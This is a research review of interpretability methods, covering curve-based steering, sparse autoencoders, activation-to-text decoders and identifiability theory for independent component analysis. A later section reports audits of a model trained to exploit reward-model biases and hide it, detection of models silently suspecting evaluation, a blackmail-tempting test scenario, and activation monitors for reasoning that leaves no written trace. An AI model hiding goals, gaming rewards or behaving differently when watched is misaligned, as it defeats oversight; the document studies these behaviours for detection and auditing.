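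| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Linear steering made it jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday. In a second experiment, which depends less on this, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did, with an *R*² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, which were the weakest case.

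Both kinds of steering start and end at the same activations, so the comparison concerns only what happens in between and doesn't show that a linear swap from Monday to Thursday would fail. The four tasks also have only one variable to change, the answer. To test two variables, Wurgaft and colleagues used prompts that teach the model an arbitrary 5 × 5 grid of words, and fitted a surface instead of a curve. Moving along one coordinate of this surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and vice versa.

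### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

Researchers found the first circles with sparse autoencoders, but these autoencoders do not represent a whole curve as one unit. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed set of directions spans the flat subspace that contains the curve, and the autoencoder uses that set for every point. In shattering, different features represent different stretches of the curve. In dilution, many overlapping features represent the curve together, and no small set is enough.

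The first tests used autoencoders on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features were active at once. The shapes shattered when fewer features were active and became diluted when more were.

They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Rebuilding a curve took far more features than the curve has dimensions, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some features were active for years with the same final digit, and others for years in the same decade. Editing one such feature can push an activation off the curve, which may be why steering with single features is often unreliable.

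The results also show that the search by Engels and colleagues can miss curves. It grouped features by direction, but features that cover different parts of the same curve need not point in similar directions. In a test on colors, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by their patterns of joint activity worked much better. This method also found a new curve for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. But they consider the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the patterns.

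A few linear directions still described Llama's curves well, so this failure of autoencoders is not evidence of a nonlinear variable in the strict sense.

### Whether any variable needs a nonlinear map

Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a nonlinearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but they already counted the circles of days and months as linear features with several dimensions. By that standard, the 2026 work has not clearly produced a counterexample. Feucht and colleagues isolated their variables with flat subspaces, and Wurgaft and colleagues changed a model's outputs directly and left intermediate variables to future work.

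*Roots for Verbs*, the abstract of a talk at Heidelberg University, poses a more direct challenge. It describes a version of DAS that moves activations part of the way along curves in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits tree-like structures such as grammar. The method found strong effects centered on verbs, and the abstract concludes that control over a model can be "robustly non-linear". But the success of a nonlinear map does not show that every linear map would fail, and the abstract reports no test on untrained models. Verbs also had no special position in the hyperbolic space, which weakens the reason for choosing that geometry.

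*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general map. It encodes an activation with an invertible function *f*, adds *α*ᵢ to chosen coordinates, and decodes the result:

*h* ← *f*⁻¹(*f*(*h*) + Σ *α*ᵢ*e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the axis of coordinate *i*. Linear steering is the special case where *f* is linear. As with other flexible featurizers, a successful edit cannot show that the model itself stores a variable nonlinearly.

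The lack of a known example is only modest evidence that none exists. Geiger and colleagues point out that much research on language models assumes linear maps are enough to find any causal structure present. A convincing counterexample would need two variables that the model demonstrably uses, a nonlinear map that changes one without changing the other, and a thorough search showing that no flat subspace does the same.

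A number's digits might be a case where a nonlinear featurization helps. On the helix, the circle of period 100 depends on both the tens and the ones. Copying that circle from 45 into 17 would combine the position for 45 with a ones digit of 7, instead of producing 47. Changing only the tens digit requires rotating the circle by 30 steps, an amount that depends on both numbers' tens digits. But this matters only if the model uses the tens digit as a variable, and the helix is not evidence that it does.

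### Why a fixed curve is safer than a flexible network

Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting curves to ordinary activations helps to rule out the contrived maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. There is good reason to agree, because the curve is fitted to activations the model produces without intervention, and so isn't chosen for how well interventions work. DAS training, by contrast, optimizes nearly the same quantity that is used to score the result.

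A curve with a simple formula also has few parameters, so it can memorize little. Engels and colleagues' circular probe has ten, two for each of five directions that they chose only by how much the activations vary along them. Even a two-dimensional subspace found by DAS in a 4,096-dimensional activation has more than 8,000 parameters, and a generic invertible network has many more.

A restrictive formula can also fail. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in a shuffled order, inserting it no longer had an effect. With the numbers in the right order, a helix fitted to 80% of them still worked on the other 20%. Engels and colleagues ran a similar check on the circle for days in Mistral, comparing a probe fitted directly to layer 8 with one restricted to the plane that their autoencoder search had found. The direct probe was slightly better in layer 8. In layer 6 it had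 almost no effect, while the restricted probe still made the model favor the new day.

Finally, points on such a curve stay close to activations that the model normally produces, so edits along the curve are less likely to activate the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues described.

A smooth curve can pass through seven average activations in any order, so a good fit at those points is little evidence for the curve. The evidence has to come from the stretches between the points or from values left out of the fit. A circle or helix is a stricter test because it restricts where the points can lie. The average activation for Friday also contains whatever else usually accompanies Friday in the prompts, so researchers still need to check that moving along the curve leaves other variables unchanged, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with the rows and columns of their grid.

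## Decoders that turn activations into text

A circle or a helix has only a few parameters to fit, while a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words has billions. Such a decoder could in principle read a variable in any code, curved or not, and researchers don't have to choose the variable in advance. But it can also make inferences using facts learned in its own training. Suppose the target model (the one under study) processes "the capital of France", and the decoder describes the activation as being about Paris. The target may have computed the city, or the decoder may have recovered the phrase from the activation and inferred the city itself.

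### Training a decoder to answer questions

LatentQA, a method that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the decoder on activations about which researchers already know something. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, the training works roughly like this:

1. Have a language model write a prompt that gives the target some attribute, such as a formal tone, together with a question about the attribute and the right answer.
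2. Run the target on the prompt and record its activations at one layer.
3. Insert these activations into the decoder's input, next to the question.
4. Fine-tune the decoder to produce the answer.

The decoder usually starts as a copy of the target model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) kept LatentQA's questions about prompts and added two kinds of training data. The first was yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. In the second, which needs no labels, the decoder receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. The full training set had about a million examples.

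To insert an activation, Karvonen and colleagues put a placeholder, a question mark, in the decoder's prompt. After the decoder's second layer, they add the recorded activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*, rescaled to the same length:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The rescaling lets one decoder read activations from different layers of the target, as well as the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such a decoder an activation oracle.

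### What a decoder can answer from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether decoders need the activations at all. They used six kinds of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA decoder with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model without any training, and with an ordinary copy that saw only the original text and the question. These are the average shares of correct answers:

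| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only, no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Like a control task for probes, the text-only baseline measures how much the decoder can do by itself. Here the decoder can do the whole task by itself, so a correct answer about a currency does not show that the target model had retrieved the currency.

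The decoder does not see the text, but it may be able to recover it from the activations, a shortcut researchers call "text inversion". Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input from the activations of Llama's layer 15, then gave an ordinary Llama only this reconstruction and the question. The ordinary Llama also averaged 0.64. Text inversion would therefore explain the scores of LatentQA decoders, though the experiment does not prove that they use it. Text inversion is also hard to rule out in general, since Nikolaou and colleagues found that different prompts almost always have different activations.

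A better test gives the target knowledge that the decoder lacks. Li and colleagues trained targets on invented biographies, then recorded activations for prompts that contained a person's name but none of the facts. When people's attributes fitted the stereotypes their names suggest, the LatentQA decoder named the right country of origin 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and attributes, it never got an answer right.

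They also ran the reverse test, training the decoder on the made-up biographies and giving it activations from a target that had never seen the biographies. The LatentQA decoder still gave the biographies' answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may be lucky guesses from a short list of invented answers, but none could have come from the target.

The failures on made-up people may instead have occurred because the activations did not contain the facts. Karvonen and colleagues note that linear probes reached only 25% accuracy on a similar dataset. They also found that target models trained on such biographies answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions, so the knowledge was fragile. On their own version of the shuffled test, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained decoder to about 14% for the activation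 oracles on open models, and reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles therefore read some information from the activations, but they were still wrong most of the time.

Training on LatentQA's data clearly matters, but the original decoder has been hard to reuse. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint. The paper used a training-free method instead, and 100 of the 500 descriptions it produced degenerated into repetition.

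### Secrets that the decoder has never seen

Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. During training, the oracle had received activations only from the original Gemma, and the test prompts did not contain the word. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

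In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions encoded in base64. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, against 52% for the earlier method. This is weaker evidence about what the target had worked out, because the encoded instructions were in the prompt and the oracle might have recovered and decoded them itself. The secret words don't have this problem, and the oracle could not have learned them from its own training. But on one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that used no activations and just had the target continue a sentence like "The secret is".

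Activation oracles also tend to guess. Karvonen and colleagues did not train them to express uncertainty, so they usually answer even when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the problem to LatentQA's training questions. In their view, many of the answers are hard to retrieve from the activations, so the training rewards guessing and text inversion.

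Bauer and colleagues replaced these questions with new ones based on the target's written reasoning. A language model splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, for example because the target has already planned its next step. Together with other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, this raised their chance-adjusted benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.435. The score for avoiding invented details first fell, because the new questions made answers more specific, then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still describe the improvement in the oracles' abilities as marginal.

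Some of their results show how much the evaluation method matters:

- An oracle asked whether a model was flattering its user got 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "No". But its probability of "Yes" was usually higher when "Yes" was right. Ranked by this probability, it scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score beat a copy of the model that read the full text, so here the activations seem to have added something.
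- On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left answers for only 19.4% of the cases.

Agreement between samples filters out random guesses, but it would not catch a stereotype that the decoder applies every time, like those in the shuffled biographies. Bauer and colleagues also found that extra training on narrow tasks never made an oracle outperform a simple linear probe, and that in many settings reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight.

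### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Question-answering data can only cover what researchers already know about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, where one model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description. The verbalizer acts as a featurizer whose coordinates are words, and the reconstructor acts as its inverse. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activation it rebuilds.

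1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text, with instructions to focus on what a language model would be "thinking about" where the snippet ends. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the target's last activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbalizer then receives new activations, without summaries, and writes a description of each one in up to about 500 tokens.
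3. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its squared error. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, and a penalty keeps it from drifting far from its starting point.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

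1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the real activation, *ĥ* is the reconstructed one, and *h̄* is the average over all activations. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text still loses some of the information in an activation. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently developed a similar method for Qwen3-8B and found that linear probes always did better than the descriptions on classification tasks.

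### Why good reconstruction does not fix the meaning

A good score shows that the description carries information about the activation. It does not show that the words have their usual meaning, because the two models only have to agree with each other. Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, and let *π* be a reversible rewriting that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Apply *π* to everything the verbalizer writes, and undo it before the reconstructor reads the text. The rebuilt activation is then

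*R*(*π*⁻¹(*π*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*)),

which is the same as before. The error hasn't changed, but every description of a rabbit now mentions a mouse. The same argument works for any reversible code, including one that no human can read.

The initial training on summaries and the penalty for drifting away from it keep the words close to English. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

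Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by changing the wording of descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor wasn't relying much on exact words or their order. Short summaries lowered it more, but they also remove real information. These tests would miss a consistent swap of two concepts, because a description that says "mouse" instead of "rabbit" would still say *souris* instead of *lapin* in French.

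Comparing descriptions with the original text can catch such errors. This comparison showed that the verbalizers made many false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention.

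A false detail like this can help reconstruction. If the name of a Korean chronicle leads the reconstructor to an activation typical of Korean history, the error goes down even though the claim is wrong. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction most. Removing false claims related to the topic hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. These differences were too noisy to use reconstruction to fact-check individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

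### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor also makes it possible to intervene by editing text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit, which the model went on to use as its rhyme. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse (and "habit" to "house", and carrots to cheese), rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the real activation:

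*h* ← *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description).

With a large enough *α*, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the edit succeeded only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This result is evidence against a swapped code, since writing "mouse" produced a mouse. But the edit might work just by promoting the word "mouse". Another experiment avoided this problem by editing words that were not part of the answer. Opus was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The setup was brittle, and the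 original behavior did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

Even successful steering mainly tests the reconstructor. A reconstructor that has learned which direction corresponds to "penalty" could steer the model that way even if the verbalizer had only guessed that the activation was about a reward. As with parasite features, the abilities to read and write a variable need separate evidence.

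### Hidden goals and suspicions of being tested

The most demanding test of these descriptions used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal. Its training included fabricated documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases (for example, by adding chocolate to recipes) and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent investigate. The agent could find the root cause using only the verbalizer and conversation with the model, without seeing any training data. Agents with sparse autoencoders did not reliably do better than agents without them.

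But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the planted goal, so it could have learned about the biases from the fabricated documents. Karvonen's oracles started from models without the secrets. An auditor who wants to uncover the goal may not care which copy the information comes from, but the difference matters for a claim about what one activation contains. There is some evidence that the activations mattered, because verbalizers trained on a later layer did not mention reward-model biases in general. This fits earlier work that found the relevant features only in earlier layers.

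Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used descriptions to detect when Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 real evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

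Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like everyday use lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But the same pattern would appear if the verbalizer recovered the style of an exam question and inferred for itself that this was a test. The steering results are harder to explain this way, because steering doesn't change the prompt. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate, although steering may also have changed the responses.

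The method can also miss a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, Opus stated this suspicion in its writing more often than the descriptions indicated it. Even tokens right next to such a statement had descriptions that didn't mention a test.

### From audits to monitoring

Descriptions have been most useful for generating hypotheses that researchers can check in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such data. An oracle might have been less convincing here, because asking whether the user is Russian already suggests an answer.

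A verbalizer is harder to use for continuous monitoring because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens.

However, Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. This is because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for monitors that only read text. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved toward work that can help safety within about 18 months.

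## Why independence does not identify hidden sources

The two models in a natural language autoencoder only have to be consistent with each other, so good reconstruction does not determine what their words mean. Autoencoders with numerical codes have a similar problem, and mathematicians have worked out how severe it is. They study data generated from known variables to check whether a method recovers those variables.

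### Unmixing a linear mixture

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that each observation *x* comes from hidden sources *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) through an invertible mixing function *f*:

*x* = *f*(*s*)

The sources are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help predict another. The researcher sees many observations *x* but neither the sources *s* nor the mixing function *f*, and looks for an unmixing map that turns each *x* back into *s*. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of a party where several people talk at once and several microphones each record a mixture of the voices. In interpretability, *x* would be an activation, the sources would be the network's variables, and the unmixing map would be a featurizer.

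In linear ICA, every observation is a weighted sum of the sources, *x* = *As*. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) lists reordering, rescaling and shifting the sources as unavoidable ambiguities, since changing the matrix *A* and adding a constant offset can compensate for them. These changes are harmless because each recovered source still depends on only one true source.

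Rotations are a more serious ambiguity. Two independent Gaussian (bell-curve) sources with equal variance form a round cloud of points, which looks the same after any rotation. Two uniform sources form a square. Turning the square by 45 degrees makes a diamond whose coordinates are no longer independent, because a point at the right-hand corner must have a second coordinate of 0.

A short calculation shows why at most one source may be Gaussian. It covers two sources with smooth densities.

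1. Transform the observations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If the sources also have variance 1, only a rotation (and perhaps a reflection) now separates the two.
2. Suppose that rotating the true sources by an angle *θ* gives *y*₁ and *y*₂, which are also independent. Their log density is then a function of *y*₁ plus a function of *y*₂, so its mixed derivative ∂²/∂*y*₁∂*y*₂ is zero everywhere.
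3. Computed from the true sources, the same derivative is cos *θ* sin *θ* (*c*₁ − *c*₂), where *c*ᵢ is the second derivative of source *i*'s log density at *s*ᵢ.

For a Gaussian with variance 1, *c* is always −1. Two Gaussian sources therefore give zero at every angle, so the rotation cannot be determined from the data. For any other smooth density, *c* varies. If even one source is non-Gaussian, *c*₁ and *c*₂ must differ somewhere, so cos *θ* sin *θ* has to be zero. The rotation is then a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or changes their signs.

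*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a proof of this kind for any number of sources. It also explains how to find the sources in practice, by searching for the weighted sums of the observations that are least Gaussian. This works because sums of independent variables tend to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves.

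### Independent coordinates from any data

If *f* can be nonlinear, there is one more harmless ambiguity. Replacing a source by its cube, for example, changes its scale nonlinearly but doesn't mix it with the others. However, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by more than these harmless changes.

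One way to build a false solution goes back to the mathematician Georges Darmois in the early 1950s. For two observed variables, it defines

*y*₁ = P(*X*₁ ≤ *x*₁)

*y*₂ = P(*X*₂ ≤ *x*₂ | *X*₁ = *x*₁)

If *x*₁ is a person's height and *x*₂ their weight, then *y*₁ is their height percentile and *y*₂ is their weight percentile among people of exactly the same height. Percentiles are always uniformly distributed. For example, 30% of people are at or below the 30th percentile. This holds for weight within every group of people of the same height, so knowing someone's height does not help predict *y*₂. Therefore *y*₁ and *y*₂ are uniform and independent, even though height and weight are not.

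The outputs need not correspond to the true sources. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *s*₂ and *x*₂ = *s*₁ − *s*₂.

| True sources | Observations | Darmois outputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.68, 0.75) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.0, 0.6) | (0.50, 0.80) |

In the first row, the sum is at most 1.2 in 68% of cases. When the sum is exactly 1.2, the difference is uniform between −0.8 and 0.8, and 0.4 lies three quarters of the way along that range. Only *s*₂ differs between the two rows, but both outputs change. Linear ICA would separate this mixture correctly. But once nonlinear maps are allowed, the Darmois outputs are just as independent as the true sources, so independence can't distinguish between them.

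Starting with *x*₂ instead of *x*₁ gives another solution. Since *y*₁ is just *x*₁ on a different scale, any observed variable can count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) calls an "absurd case". One can also transform the data before applying the construction.

Knowing how the sources are distributed does not identify them either. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that one can transform each uniform output separately to give it the same distribution as the true source. Gresele and colleagues note that the construction also produces independent outputs when the true sources depend on each other. In that case, its outputs cannot be the true sources.

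### Rotating the sources without leaving a trace

Another construction starts from the sources and relies on the fact that rotating independent standard Gaussians leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, suppose two sources are each uniform between 0 and 1, and in one sample their values are (0.9, 0.5).

1. Convert each value to a normal score, the point on a standard bell curve with the same percentile. The 90th percentile is at 1.28 and the 50th at 0, so the pair becomes (1.28, 0).
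2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives (0.91, 0.91).
3. Convert each score back to a percentile, which gives (0.82, 0.82).

| True sources | Normal scores | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.28, −1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

The joint distribution of the normal scores is circularly symmetric, so the rotation moves individual points without changing the distribution. After the last step, the new coordinates are again independent and uniform, like the true sources. But raising *s*₁ alone from 0.5 to 0.9 changes both new coordinates.

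Call the whole transformation *m*, so that the new coordinates are *s*′ = *m*(*s*). An observation can then be written in two ways:

*x* = *f*(*s*) = *f*(*m*⁻¹(*s*′))

A model with sources *s*′ and mixing function *f* ∘ *m*⁻¹ predicts exactly the same data as the true model, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Nearly every angle gives a different false solution. For other source distributions, the first and last steps of the construction use each source's own percentiles.

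### Twelve thousand autoencoders

Machine learning researchers met this problem when they tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate follows one factor behind the data, such as an object's size. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations is impossible in general without labels or further assumptions. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the joint distribution but make every new coordinate depend on every factor almost everywhere. Their proof uses the rotation construction with a matrix that has no zero entries.

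If a method finds the right factors for one model of the data, it finds the wrong ones for another model that produces identical data. But the theorem does not rule out success on real images, since real data may have extra structure and a method may happen to favor solutions that fit it.

To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They compared six methods, each with its own penalty to encourage disentanglement, on seven sets of images with known factors. They tried each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds, then scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

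Method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a bad setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if researchers could recognize the runs that happened to disentangle well, but that seems to require labels. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, showed no clear relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also used labels to pick the best settings on one data set and compared them with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed on the same data set and measure, the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed.

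The penalties did not fully achieve independence either. A variational autoencoder encodes each image as a distribution over possible codes. As the penalties grew, the coordinates of codes sampled from these distributions generally became less correlated, but the coordinates of the distributions' means, which researchers usually take as the representation, generally became more correlated.

### Restricting how the sources mix

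Some ways out add an auxiliary variable, such as a label or time that shifts the sources' distribution, while others restrict the mixing function. A restriction has to exclude the false solutions without excluding the true one. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, compared several:

| Mixing function | Are the sources identifiable? |
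|---|---|
| Linear | Yes, with at most one Gaussian source |
| Conformal (preserves angles locally) | Yes, under mild conditions on the sources |
| Orthogonal (sources push the observations in perpendicular directions) | Locally; the full question was open |
| Volume-preserving | No |
| Any smooth invertible function | No |

Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that two sources mixed by a conformal map are identifiable up to a rotation, under some further assumptions. Buchholz and colleagues later removed the rotational ambiguity and extended the result to more than two sources. With three or more sources and equally many observed variables, few conformal maps exist, so assuming that the mixing is conformal is very strong. The assumption is weaker when there are more observed variables than sources, as there might be with activations.

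Requiring maps to preserve volume also leaves too many possibilities to identify the sources. If two sources are uniform on a square, stirring the square like an incompressible liquid keeps the points evenly spread, so the new coordinates are also uniform and independent.

Gresele and colleagues justify the orthogonal case with a causal argument. At the party, nobody has arranged the speakers' positions to suit one another or the microphones, so each voice should affect the recordings in its own way. They express this by requiring small changes in different sources to have perpendicular effects. Darmois solutions generally break this rule. In the height and weight example, changing *y*₂ alters only weight, while changing *y*₁ alters height and usually weight too, so the two effects are usually not perpendicular.

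In the table, "locally" means that one cannot gradually deform the true solution into a false one through other permitted solutions. A false solution might still exist some distance away.

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) develops the related idea that each source should influence the observations in a sufficiently distinct way. This approach needs many more observed dimensions than sources. All of these results are hard to apply to activations because it is hard to justify the assumption that a network mixes its variables in the required way.

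### Sharp corners in the sources

*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (Manring and Huang, 2026) allows a much broader class of mixing functions but places stronger conditions on the sources. The mixing function and its inverse must be real analytic (given locally by power series). This includes networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, but not those with the common ReLU function, which has a corner. The sources must all share one known distribution whose density has at least one corner. The main example is the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to *e*^(−|*s*|) and has a corner at 0.

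Let *h* be the map from the true sources to the recovered ones, and *ρ* the density of a single source. If *h* leaves the joint distribution unchanged, the rule for changing variables gives

Σ log *ρ*(*s*ᵢ) − Σ log *ρ*(*h*ᵢ(*s*)) = log |det *J*(*s*)|,

where *J* is the matrix of *h*'s derivatives. The right side is analytic and so has no corners. On the left, the first sum has a corner wherever a true source is 0. The second sum has to cancel these corners, so some recovered source must be 0 exactly where that true source is 0. A further argument with power series shows that the two must be equal up to sign.

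The rotation construction fails here because its first step converts Laplace values to normal scores. This conversion is not analytic because the Laplace density has a corner. Both assumptions are necessary, since the false solutions are possible again if the conversion can have a corner or if the sources are Gaussian.

Manring and Huang tested this on artificial data with normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks trained to match the data's distribution. They measured the average correlation between the learned and true sources, where 1 is perfect. These are the results for 15 sources with a tanh network:

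| Source distribution | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.965 | 0.925 |
| Mixture of two Laplace distributions | 0.937 | 0.919 |
| Gaussian | 0.514 | 0.503 |
| Gamma | 0.511 | 0.442 |
| Triangular | 0.453 | 0.461 |
| Laplace with its tails cut off | 0.484 | 0.469 |

The last two distributions have corners and meet the theorem's conditions, but recovery still failed, as Manring and Huang expected. These sources are bounded, and on a bounded range an analytic function can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the false solutions. A trained network can therefore get very close to a false solution that the theorem excludes. With five Laplace sources and mixture A, replacing tanh with a version of ReLU reduced the score from 0.944 to 0.143.

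They also trained ten models on the daily returns of 15 stocks. The true sources are unknown there, so they compared the models with one another. The average correlation between models was 0.871 under a Laplace assumption about the sources and 0.516 under a Gaussian one. The Laplace assumption therefore made training more repeatable, but this doesn't show that the models found the true sources, because models that share a wrong assumption could also agree.

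An earlier theorem assumes the reverse, with mixing functions made of flat pieces and smooth sources. The two sets of assumptions can't both hold for the same data, so a researcher with a set of activations has to decide which, if either, is realistic.

### Autoencoders trained on activations

Suppose a nonlinear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs a language model's activations from independent coordinates. This does not show that the coordinates are the model's variables unless the researcher can justify a restriction like those above.

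The difference matters when the researcher intervenes. In the rotation example, suppose the true sources are (0.9, 0.5) for the base input and (0.5, 0.5) for the source input. The autoencoder's coordinates are then (0.82, 0.82) and (0.50, 0.50). Replacing the base input's first coordinate with the source input's gives (0.50, 0.82), which decodes to the true sources (0.74, 0.74). The researcher meant to change one variable but changed both, and neither matches its value in the source input.

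Independence is also a doubtful assumption for language. A text that mentions Paris is more likely than others to mention France, so if a model has a variable for each, they are probably correlated. If they are, an autoencoder with fully independent coordinates cannot have found both.

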